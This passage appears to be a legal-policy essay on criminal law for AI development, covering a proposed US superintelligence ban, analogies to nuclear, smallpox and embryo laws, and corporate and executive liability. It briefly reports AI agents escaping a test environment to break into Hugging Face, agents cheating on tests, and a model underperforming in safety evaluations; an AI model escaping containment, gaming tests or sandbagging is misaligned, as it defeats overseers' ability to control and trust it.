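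This reasoning depends on superintelligence being that hard to control, and the evidence for that is indirect. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from their test environment, but people removed them within days. The sponsors can answer that a superintelligent system would be better at avoiding removal, which is partly true by definition. A system able to disempower humanity is dangerous whatever its owner intends, as a bomb is. A system that beats people at most mental tasks might not be, since it could lack any means of acting on its own. A system with just one precursor trait is even further from causing a catastrophe.

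The ban is best justified for systems that could disempower humanity, but it is also hardest to enforce against them. Nobody can test for that ability by letting a system try, so a jury would have to rely on experts' predictions. It is much easier to show that a model speeds up AI research, but that is a much weaker reason to imprison someone.

Even someone who accepts the sponsors' reasoning could doubt that the ban should be permanent. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill, told the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". If researchers later found a reliable way to control such systems, the ban would keep people from medical and scientific advances that might save many lives. Congress could repeal the ban, but if it instead expired after ten years, its supporters would have to persuade Congress to renew it.

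A national ban also leaves other countries free to continue. President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins the race to superintelligence "wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek such an agreement, but the American ban would not depend on one. If the ban allowed a less careful developer abroad to build superintelligence first, it could increase the danger. But if the main danger is that any developer would lose control, stopping any project reduces it.

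### Does the bill outlaw models already in use?

Schlangen's strongest objection is that, if the bill's sponsors are right about today's models, the bill would make frontier developers criminals for systems that millions of people already use. In the press release for the bill's introduction, the sponsors said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are precursor traits.

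The other traits have the same problem. A chatbot that bluffs at poker can deceive humans. An agent that rewrites its own instructions after a failed task modifies one of its functions, at least on a broad reading. Courts might read the traits more narrowly, but a developer facing 20 years in prison would have to guess how narrowly.

Supporters would reasonably reply that the danger has already arrived and the law should cover it, since a model does not become safe because many people use it. Under the sponsors' summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors evidently expected it to find some in existing systems. But it makes little sense to ask a company to remove a capability under official supervision while its possession of the model is a serious crime. A ban that covers existing models needs a period in which developers can declare,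 secure and change them without being punished.

Schlangen also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done. By itself, this objection is weak. Laws against possessing nuclear weapons also punish people before any harm occurs, and abstract endangerment offences such as drunk driving routinely do the same. The objection is stronger for abilities that also have valuable uses. A model that helps researchers build better AI may also help them develop vaccines, while a bomb has few peaceful uses.

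The recklessness standard makes the breadth of the traits a more serious problem. Suppose an executive knows that a model doubles the speed of the company's AI research, but has excellent evidence that the model is under control. The executive is guilty if prosecutors only have to prove recklessness about whether the model has the trait, but not if they have to prove recklessness about the danger of losing control. The second version would punish culpable people, but it would no longer ban the systems whatever the precautions, because evidence of good precautions would be a defence.

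The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends vague boundaries, according to a Resistbot petition, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He argues that laws often regulate categories that experts have to interpret, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late. This is right about regulation, where a drug manufacturer can wait for the regulator to decide whether its product is a medicine. But if experts first interpret the category at a criminal trial, the accused learns whether the system was illegal only after deciding to build it.

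Even some people who share the sponsors' fears have not backed their proposal. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The sponsors say their 20-year maximum is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but the main American law, the Atomic Energy Act, is much harsher. Anyone who knowingly takes part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years in prison and possibly life. Twenty years is the maximum under another federal statute, for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme.

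The nuclear law also applies only to people who act knowingly, while recklessness is enough under the superintelligence bill. A physicist building a bomb would almost certainly know it, but an AI developer might train a model for ordinary commercial reasons and discover afterwards that it greatly accelerates AI research. So although the superintelligence bill carries a lower sentence, it is not the milder law for everyone.

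The Atomic Energy Act defines an atomic weapon as a device whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon or to help develop one. A nuclear power plant contains dangerous material and may explode, but it is not a weapon under this definition. The superintelligence bill has no equivalent way to separate dangerous systems from useful ones, because the same general abilities can make a model both.

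### Smallpox, embryos and image generators

Other laws forbid people to make or possess things too, and they differ in how the legislature drew the line.

| What the law restricts | What brings it under the law | What falls outside the offence | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological agents (US) | Someone has them for use as a weapon | Protective, research and other peaceful uses | Up to life |
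| Smallpox virus (US) | It can cause smallpox, or derives from the virus and keeps over 85% of its gene sequence | Work the health secretary authorizes | 25 years to life |
| Gene-edited or cloned human embryos (China) | Someone implants one in a human or an animal | Laboratory research without implantation | Up to 7 years |
| AI tools for child abuse images (British bill) | Someone made or adapted the tool for that purpose | General image models that people might misuse | Up to 5 years |

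Under the general American law on biological weapons, 18 U.S.C. 175, guilt mostly depends on purpose. The law also makes it a lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, to knowingly possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors can therefore convict someone who keeps a large stock of deadly toxin at home without proving a plan to attack anyone. This test is hard to apply to frontier models, since a developer can nearly always point to a peaceful purpose.

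The smallpox law is the closest precedent for the superintelligence ban. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. In 2004 Congress banned anyone from making or possessing the virus without official authority, however good their laboratory, because a single escape could bring the disease back.

Congress chose a measurable threshold of 85 per cent of the smallpox virus's gene sequence, but by some measures other poxviruses exceed it, including the one in the smallpox vaccine. Scientists worried that ordinary research had become a crime, and a federal advisory board recommended repealing the law. In 2008 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the definition did not cover other naturally occurring poxviruses. If scientists could misread a threshold for a virus whose complete gene sequence they knew, developers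 will have much more trouble with a phrase like "could lead to superintelligence".

China's experience shows how a legislature can ban a single act rather than a whole technology. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had genetically edited. Chinese rules prohibited such experiments, but no specific crime covered them. In 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Most people objected to his making heritable changes to children who could not consent, which the offence did not describe.

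China amended its criminal code the following year to ban implanting an edited or cloned embryo where the circumstances are serious. Implantation is a definite event that a clinic's records can prove, and researchers know when they are about to do it. The word "serious" leaves some uncertainty, but only for people who have already implanted such an embryo.

The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it a crime to make, possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted to generate images of child sexual abuse. The offence does not cover a general image model just because a criminal could misuse it. In November 2025 the government proposed letting ministers authorize AI developers and child protection groups to test whether models can produce such images. Without that permission, people who tested a model's safeguards risked committing a crime if the safeguards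 failed. A ban on superintelligence would need a similar exception so that researchers could examine a suspect system before destroying it.

In all these cases, people can tell whether the law applies by looking at a purpose, a gene sequence or an event. Whether the superintelligence bill applies depends instead on what a system can do, which its developers may not know until they have trained and tested it.

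### A ban based on place

U.S. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a very different ban in January 2025, in the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. The bill's stated aim is to prohibit Americans from advancing AI capabilities within China. It would forbid importing AI technology developed in China or exporting any to China. Wilful violations would carry the penalties of existing export control law, which allows up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as the superintelligence bill.

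Location is relatively easy to prove. Shipping records show where a chip went, and a contract shows whether a partner is a Chinese university. The wilfulness requirement also protects people who didn't know they were breaking the law.

The bill's definition of AI, however, is broad enough to cover a payroll program, because it includes any automated process that relies on computation, even in part, "to determine outcomes". The bill's definition of technology also covers computer memory and hard drives made to run AI. An American who downloaded a harmless translation model from a Chinese developer's website could arguably be importing banned technology.

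Hawley wants to keep American knowledge from strengthening a rival's army, and the bill defines China's strategy of using civilian research for military ends. The harm the bill targets depends on who gets the technology, not on whether the technology is dangerous in itself. Helping a Chinese hospital build a program that reads X-rays could be a crime under the bill, while training an uncontrollable system in Texas would not be. An offence meant to prevent catastrophic AI accidents should cover the Texan system and exclude the hospital's program.

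### Banning recursive self-improvement

In November 2026 Casar called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. In September, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic had warned that automating AI research could trigger an "intelligence explosion", as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. Casar posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. On the podcast *Machine Gods*, Casar said a "skinny bill" should be a priority in the next Congress and might even attract Republican support.

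Banning recursive self-improvement has an advantage over banning superintelligence because it restricts how companies work, which they already know. But when asked on the podcast how the ban would operate, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which, according to Schlangen, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it.

Self-improvement is difficult to define because AI companies already automate much of their research. Ganglani points out that even an automatic search for the best training settings is a weak form of self-improvement. The table compares a ban on automating AI research with a narrower ban on letting AI systems train and deploy a more capable successor without human approval.

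| Practice | Ban on automating AI research | Ban on training successors without approval |
|---|---|---|
| A program searches for the best training settings | Arguably illegal | Legal |
| An agent writes and runs tests of a new model | Probably illegal | Legal |
| Agents design and run experiments that staff approve | Illegal | Legal |
| Agents train a better successor and put it to use without approval | Illegal | Illegal |

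The first ban would stop work at every frontier company, including much of its safety research. Like China's ban on implanting edited embryos, the second forbids a definite act that leaves records. But it might achieve little, because a company could have someone approve each training run without understanding it, and research could continue to accelerate while people were formally in charge. A regulator could make approval more meaningful by requiring the approver to review a written risk assessment and limiting how many runs one person may approve in a week. But if the speed of progress is itself the danger, as the scientists' warning suggests, human approval will not remove it. The law would then have to limit the scale of automated research, for example by capping the computing power agents may use for it.

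### What a clear prohibition would need

Computing power is the most obvious basis for a measurable threshold, because developers know how much they plan to use and data centres keep records. The Sanders and Casar bill already uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to decide which systems its temporary pause covers. But training a system to the same level of ability can take less computation every year. If the amount fell by two-thirds annually, a dangerous system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, which is below the bill's threshold. Lowering the threshold would keep that system covered, but it would also cover many harmless ones.

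A threshold based on abilities tracks the danger more closely but is easier to manipulate. If the law banned any model that beat experts at 80 of 100 published tasks, a developer could train its model to fail 21 of them. A model might also underperform without being trained to, as an OpenAI model did in some safety research.

It would be better to use the two kinds of threshold for different purposes. Computing power can determine who has to consult the regulator, since a developer can check it before training begins. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would then have to do some paperwork, but nobody would go to prison merely for building it. Experts can determine which projects the law forbids by judging the systems' abilities from tests, the developer's plans and evidence from earlier models.

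The experts' judgement should take the form of an advance ruling. According to Roll Call, the superintelligence bill would require companies to submit plans to the new department before development. The department could then rule, within a fixed time, on whether each project is prohibited. A developer that had described its project truthfully could rely on a favourable ruling until new evidence led the department to withdraw it. A developer that received an unfavourable ruling could challenge it in court before training anything. This would also meet Yampolskiy's concern, because experts would interpret the category early enough for a developer to appeal a mistaken ruling before anyone risked prison.

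The crime would then be to go ahead with a project knowing that the department had prohibited it, or to avoid a ruling by knowingly concealing a project that needed one. Prosecutors would have to prove that the accused knew about the ruling or the duty to seek one, but would not have to convince a jury that the system was superintelligent. Recklessness would be too low a standard for such a ban, because someone could commit the offence even while taking excellent precautions.

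The law also has to deal with accidents. Training can produce abilities that nobody predicted, so a developer with a favourable ruling might end up with a prohibited system. If possession were immediately a crime, the developer's safest course would be to delete the evidence and say nothing. The statute should give the developer a short time, perhaps 24 hours, to stop the training run, isolate the system and notify the department, which would decide whether to examine the system or destroy it. Anyone who knowingly kept using the system after that could be prosecuted.

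Advance rulings share the weaknesses of licensing, since the department could be too cautious or too close to the industry. A secret project would also escape review until someone found it. Very large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity, but secret projects will be harder to detect if it becomes possible to train dangerous systems in an ordinary data centre.

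## Who should be guilty: the company, its executives or its engineers?

Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, so an offence has to specify which of them it covers. In the running example, an engineer notices that nobody has run the test for biological weapons, a manager leaves this out of the launch summary, the chief executive approves the release, and a second engineer puts the model online. Prosecutors could charge any of these people, the company, or both.

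### How a company becomes guilty

A company cannot think, so courts attribute to it what its people do and know. American federal courts apply a broad rule called *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". Under this rule, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the employee disobeyed instructions. Managers at a Hilton hotel in Portland told a purchasing agent not to take part in a boycott of certain suppliers, but he threatened one of those suppliers anyway, and in 1972 an appeals court upheld the company's conviction.

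Some courts also combine what different employees know when deciding what a company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals, and the court let the jury combine what all the bank's employees knew. If one engineer knows that a model has not been tested and another knows that it is being released, a court may treat the company as knowing that it is releasing an untested model, even though no single employee knows both facts.

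English courts attribute much less of employees' conduct to the company. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price after the cheap packets had run out, because the shop's manager had not checked the shelves. Tesco escaped conviction because the House of Lords considered the manager too junior to count as the company. This approach favours large companies, whose directors rarely handle such details.

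In 2023 Parliament made companies guilty of fraud and other economic crimes if a senior manager commits them while acting within the scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole business or a substantial part of it. The head of a product division would probably qualify, but the engineer who puts the model online would not. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, extends the 2023 rule to all crimes. Slabe wrote in August 2026 that English law had recently been widened but was still narrower than American law.

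Britain also has failure-to-prevent offences, which do not require anyone senior to be involved. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe or helps a customer evade tax, unless the company proves that it had proper procedures to prevent this. Since September 2025, large organisations have faced a similar offence for fraud intended to benefit them.

### When no person committed the crime

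All these rules require a human to have committed a crime, so they work poorly when an AI system does the harm by itself. No employee told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so American prosecutors would have no hacking offence by an employee to attribute to the company. An agent is not a senior manager either, and it cannot trigger a failure-to-prevent offence because software cannot commit bribery or fraud in law.

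Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, calls this a responsibility gap. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for harm caused by machines that behave in ways their makers could not foresee. Krook thinks the gap will widen as agents hire people through online job platforms. An agent could pay one person to rent a van and another to collect a parcel, and neither would know they were helping with a robbery. Krook favours strict liability offences and offences of poor corporate governance for developers.

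If managers know that AI agents have escaped before and restart the test without repairing the containment, they have consciously taken a risk. That is human conduct, which the ordinary rules can attribute to the company. The same is true of skipping a test or forging its result. Legislators need a new rule only where an AI system causes harm and prosecutors cannot show that any particular person was reckless.

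### Slabe's offence, element by element

Slabe proposes a failure-to-prevent offence that would not require any person to have committed a crime. Prosecutors would have to prove two elements, and the company could then raise a defence.

The first element is that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold in the statute. Prosecutors need not show that the system knew or intended anything. Slabe gives no figure for the threshold. A threshold as high as the Future of Life Institute's $1 billion would exclude the Hugging Face breach, Slabe's main example. A threshold of $1 million might cover it, along with many less alarming failures.

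The second element is that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes internal use, as in the Hugging Face case. Suppose one company publishes a model, and another removes its safeguards and runs it as an agent that damages a hospital's network. The first company meets this element because it developed the model and deployed it by releasing it. But the second might escape guilt, because the element requires both and it arguably did not develop the model. Counting substantial modification as development would fix this.

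The company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it. The reference to assisting and encouraging suggests that Slabe also wants to cover models that help human criminals. But Slabe's first element requires the system's conduct to have caused the harm, and a chatbot that gives a murderer advice may not have caused the murder. Slabe says elsewhere that a material contribution would be enough, so a statute would have to choose between the two tests.

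Because the offence requires harm, it would not cover a company whose untested model nobody happened to misuse. Slabe mentions an American precedent that would fit that case better. Banks commit a federal crime if they wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and TD Bank pleaded guilty over such failures in 2024. Prosecutors do not have to show that the bank's failure let a particular drug dealer get away. A similar AI offence could punish a developer for wilfully failing to maintain an adequate testing programme.

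### Treating the AI as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would rather repair the existing doctrine. He would have courts treat an AI system's conduct as a company's own, much as they treat an employee's, if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. Courts would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

| | Diamantis | Slabe |
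|---|---|---|
| Link between company and system | The company controls the system and benefits from it | The company developed and deployed the system |
| What prosecutors prove | Every element of an existing crime, including a state of mind | Harm above the threshold, and the system's part in it |
| Effect of good precautions | None on guilt | Acquittal, if the company proves them |

Diamantis's proposal would spare legislators from writing a new offence for each kind of harm. If a company's agent broke into a computer, prosecutors could use the existing law against hacking. But Slabe objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt. If two companies' agents escaped, one from an excellent test environment and the other from a carelessly built one, both companies could be guilty of the same crime. Diamantis could reply that American prosecutors already consider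 a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it, and that judges can reduce the fine. But the careful company would still depend on their leniency.

Diamantis's two conditions, control and benefit, also fit escaped agents badly. A company does not in any ordinary sense control an agent that has broken out, and OpenAI hardly benefited from agents that cheated on its own tests. Courts could count the power to train an agent and shut it down as control, but they would find it harder to identify a benefit. The proposal works better for an agent that breaks the law in doing its job, for instance by fixing prices with a competitor's agent. Slabe's offence is better suited to accidents in testing.

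### Who should have to prove that the precautions were reasonable?

Slabe calls the offence a negligence offence in substance, with the burden of persuasion reversed. Suppose the jurors think there is a 40 per cent chance that the company's precautions were reasonable. They would have to acquit if prosecutors had to prove negligence beyond reasonable doubt, but they must convict if the company has to prove on the balance of probabilities that its precautions were reasonable.

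Slabe argues that this burden is justified because the company holds the evidence. Courts have accepted similar arguments. In *R v Davies* (2002), the English Court of Appeal upheld a similar burden that workplace safety law places on employers. The judges noted that employers choose to run a regulated business, that they know what precautions they took, and that the offence did not then carry a prison sentence. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to make defendants prove some defences, provided that prosecutors still prove every element of the crime.

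A British bribery case shows how prosecuting a company can go wrong. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, reported its own managing director's bribes to the police. When prosecuted, it argued that such a small office did not need elaborate anti-bribery rules because everyone knew that bribery was wrong. A jury convicted the firm in 2018, but by then it had no business or assets, so the judge imposed no punishment.

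Frontier developers can keep far better records than Skansen did, but nobody has settled which precautions are reasonable for a frontier model. Jurors would also judge a developer's precautions after something had gone badly wrong, when a missing one is likely to look obvious. Slabe says a responsible company would have "little to worry about", which is too optimistic without official guidance. The British government had to publish guidance on preventing fraud before the offence of failing to prevent it took effect, and the same should be required for an AI offence.

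A milder rule would require the company to produce evidence of its precautions, after which prosecutors would have to prove that they were unreasonable. Prosecutors would not have to disprove every precaution a company might invent, but any remaining doubt would still count against them. Slabe's full reversal of the burden of proof is tolerable for an offence that only companies can commit and that leads to fines and supervision, but a legislature should go no further than the milder rule when an executive faces prison.

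### The chief executive who overrules the safety team

Slabe also cites two American cases that are the basis of the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which executives can be convicted of crimes they did not personally commit. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a small drug company that had shipped adulterated and misbranded medicines. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of John Park, who ran a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, after inspectors repeatedly found signs of rats in its warehouses. Park had delegated the cleaning to subordinates, but the Court held that an officer is guilty if they had the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and did not do so.

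Under *Park*, an officer can argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation. Slabe treats this defence as a precedent for separating the harmful act from the question of fault, but *Park* does not support the reversed burden of proof, because the officer only has to produce some evidence of powerlessness. Prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had the power to act.

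The punishments in both cases were light. Park paid a $250 fine. But in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, a father and son whose egg company had caused a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty but said they did not know the eggs were contaminated.

Suppose the head of safety asks for two more weeks to finish the biological weapons test, and the chief executive refuses and releases the model. If Congress applied the *Park* rule to a testing statute, the chief executive would clearly be guilty, because they had the power to wait. A chief executive whose staff had hidden the missing test might also be guilty, because the rule does not depend on what the officer knew. Convicting officers regardless of what they knew is acceptable when the penalty is a modest fine or perhaps a temporary ban from the industry, but it is a poor basis for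 years in prison. The offence of reckless release already covers a chief executive who understood the danger.

Overruling the safety team should not be a crime in itself. Safety staff can be wrong, and a chief executive may have good evidence from outside evaluators that a model is harmless. If every disagreement carried a risk of prison, some chief executives would stop releasing useful models, and others would hire safety staff who never objected. A better rule would require the chief executive to record the reasons for overruling the team and send them to the board and the regulator before the release. This would take an honest executive about an hour and give prosecutors evidence of what the executive understood at the time.

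### Britain's offence for reckless bankers

Britain created a crime for a similar kind of decision after the 2008 financial crisis. Under section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, a senior manager of a bank can receive up to seven years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that:

- the manager took a decision about the bank's business, agreed to it or failed to prevent it;
- the manager knew that carrying it out might cause the bank to fail;
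- the manager's conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of a person in that position;
- the decision did cause the bank to fail.

The offence took effect in March 2016, and no prosecution appears to have followed. One reason is that few British banks have failed since. The British arm of Silicon Valley Bank arguably met the offence's definition of failure in 2023, when the Bank of England used its emergency powers to transfer it to HSBC, but its trouble began with its American parent. Even after a clear failure, prosecutors would struggle to prove that one decision caused it, because a bank usually fails after many bad loans and a loss of confidence. Causation would be as hard to prove after an AI disaster.

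The offence may have made some bankers more careful despite the lack of prosecutions, but nobody can measure that effect. Civil enforcement has more of a track record. Britain requires banks to give regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that did not work properly, leaving many unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not adequately supervising the supplier that built the system.

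An AI statute could copy the bank offence's restriction to senior people and its high standard of fault. It should leave out the requirement that the institution fail, because the equivalent for AI would be the catastrophe. The written statements of responsibility are also worth copying, and they do not depend on criminal law.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

The most prominent criminal investigation of an AI developer concerns a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which a gunman killed two people and wounded six. On 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced that state prosecutors were investigating whether OpenAI was criminally responsible, because the accused gunman had used ChatGPT while planning the attack.

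Perry (2026) reports in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* that the accused had asked the chatbot when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters, and how many victims it takes to attract media attention. The investigation later grew to include the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, whose suspected killer had also used ChatGPT.

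*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), from the Florida Attorney General's Office, bases its legal theory on Florida law, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* reports that he also acknowledged being in "uncharted territory".

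Uthmeier's comparison with a person helps the prosecution less than it seems to. A librarian who told a stranger when the campus was busiest would not be guilty of murder. A person who answered all the gunman's questions in one sitting should have become suspicious, but suspicion is not enough either, because aiding and abetting generally requires intending the crime to succeed, as Just Security explains. OpenAI has argued in a civil suit over the same shooting that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

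The criminal investigation was still open on 29 September, when *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) described it as a probe into possible charges. The accused gunman's trial will not start until June 2027, according to *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (Chaney, 2026).

Florida is suing OpenAI and Sam Altman in a separate civil case, alleging that the company misled the public and suppressed internal safety warnings. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 September Uthmeier asked the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the request as undecided.

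### "Practical control"

On 8 September Uthmeier proposed a law that would allow criminal penalties for companies that own, control or distribute an AI system that takes part in a crime. This would include companies with "practical control" over the system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. The law would not depend on the old rules about accomplices. Penalties might include fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of business in Florida.

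Uthmeier's office published no bill and did not specify what a company would have to know or intend, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reported that legislators would not consider the proposal until their regular session begins in March 2027, unless someone called a special session.

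Practical control is a sensible starting point, because whoever had it could have prevented the harm. But several companies can control different parts of the same system. Suppose a developer trains a model, a start-up turns it into a tutoring app, and a school company chooses the app's safety settings. If the app helps a pupil plan an attack, all three could be liable under Uthmeier's description, even if the only mistake was that the school company switched off a filter. A better law would hold each company responsible only for the part it controlled, and only if it was at least reckless about the danger.

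### A user's crime and a developer's recklessness

Florida's theory makes a developer's guilt depend on what a user did, while guilt for unsafe development depends on what the developer knew and did before anyone misused the model. A developer that tests its model thoroughly could still be guilty under Florida's theory if it sells the model to a murderer. One that ignores clear evidence of danger could be guilty of unsafe development even if none of its customers are criminals.

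American prosecutors have found it hard to convict companies for their customers' crimes unless the business was built around those crimes. Just Security compares the cases against Backpage and FedEx. Staff at Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for prostitution, edited the advertisements to disguise what they offered and coached customers on how to pass the site's checks. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and juries convicted three others. FedEx allegedly kept delivering for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it treated them like any other customer. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial.

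Like FedEx, ChatGPT offers the same service to everyone, and most people use it lawfully. Its help can be specific, as Backpage's was, because it answers each user's particular question. But software produces those answers, so they don't show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting to happen.

A prosecution for unsafe development would need different evidence. Prosecutors would ask whether OpenAI had tested how its model responds to someone who seems to be planning an attack, what the tests found, and who decided to release it. Florida's published subpoena list includes policies on threats and on cooperation with the police, public statements, organizational charts and employee lists, but not safety evaluations or their results. Even a successful prosecution on the current theory might therefore reveal little about whether OpenAI developed its models recklessly.

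### Engineers and scapegoats

Prosecutors often find it easiest to charge the person closest to the accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show, but found no basis for charging the company. Federal crash investigators found that the driver's distraction was the immediate cause, but also criticized Uber for poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

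The equivalent person at an AI company might be the engineer on call when an alarm sounds, or the one who misconfigured a test environment. As in aviation, punishing their honest mistakes would mostly teach them to stay quiet. Engineers should be guilty of what they knowingly do themselves, such as deleting logs to deceive the regulator, secretly disabling containment, or forging a result, even if a manager told them to forge it.

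The case is harder when an engineer believes a model is dangerous but releases it on the chief executive's orders. The engineer bears some blame, even if a colleague would have done it instead. But prosecutors need engineers to testify against the people who gave the order, and engineers who feared the same charge would stay silent. The bank offence avoids this problem by covering only senior managers. An offence of reckless release could likewise cover only people with the authority to stop the release.

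The table applies these rules to the running example.

| What happened | Individual who should be guilty | Should the company be guilty? |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive reads the biologist's memo and orders the release despite an engineer's objection | The chief executive | Yes |
| A senior manager hides the missing test from the chief executive to avoid a delay | The manager | Yes |
| A junior engineer forges the result, and nobody else knows | The engineer | Only if its checks were poor |
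| The testing software crashes but reports that it finished | Nobody | No, if it took reasonable care |

Companies might respond by appointing someone to take the blame, such as a "chief safety officer" who signs every approval but cannot delay a launch. The law should therefore base responsibility on the power to stop a release, as *Park* does, and give little weight to a signature from someone without that power. Prosecutors should also be suspicious when a company seeking leniency blames a single employee, as Boeing's acquitted pilot said his employer had done.

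The company can also take the blame for what its executives did. The law professor Brandon Garrett found that American prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of the cases they settled with companies between 2001 and 2014. A board may be willing to spend shareholders' money to end an investigation before it reaches the company's leaders.

### Who pays the company's fine

Slabe argues that convicting a company affects its shareholders, who lose money, and its officers, who risk their careers. But the loss often falls on people who had no say in the decision. If a chief executive owns 0.1 per cent of a company that pays a $600 million fine, the executive's share is $600,000. An executive who earned a $2 million bonus for launching on time is still $1.4 million better off. The other shareholders, including pension funds, bear nearly all of the fine. A non-profit foundation owned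 about a quarter of OpenAI after its 2025 restructuring, so a $600 million fine on OpenAI could cost that charity around $150 million.

There is some justification for making shareholders bear the punishment, since they would have kept the profits from an early launch and those with enough votes can replace the board. Employees and customers have more reason to complain if the company pays its fine by cutting salaries, raising prices or shrinking its safety team. In 1981 the law professor John Coffee proposed that convicted companies pay in newly issued shares instead of cash. This would make each existing share worth less, so shareholders would bear the loss and the company would keep its money for salaries and safety work.

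A court can also impose orders that harm innocent people less. Slabe notes that it can put a convicted company on probation, make it withdraw a model, and make it build a compliance programme under supervision. A rule that takes back the $2 million bonus would make the early launch unprofitable for the chief executive in this example, without costing the other shareholders anything.
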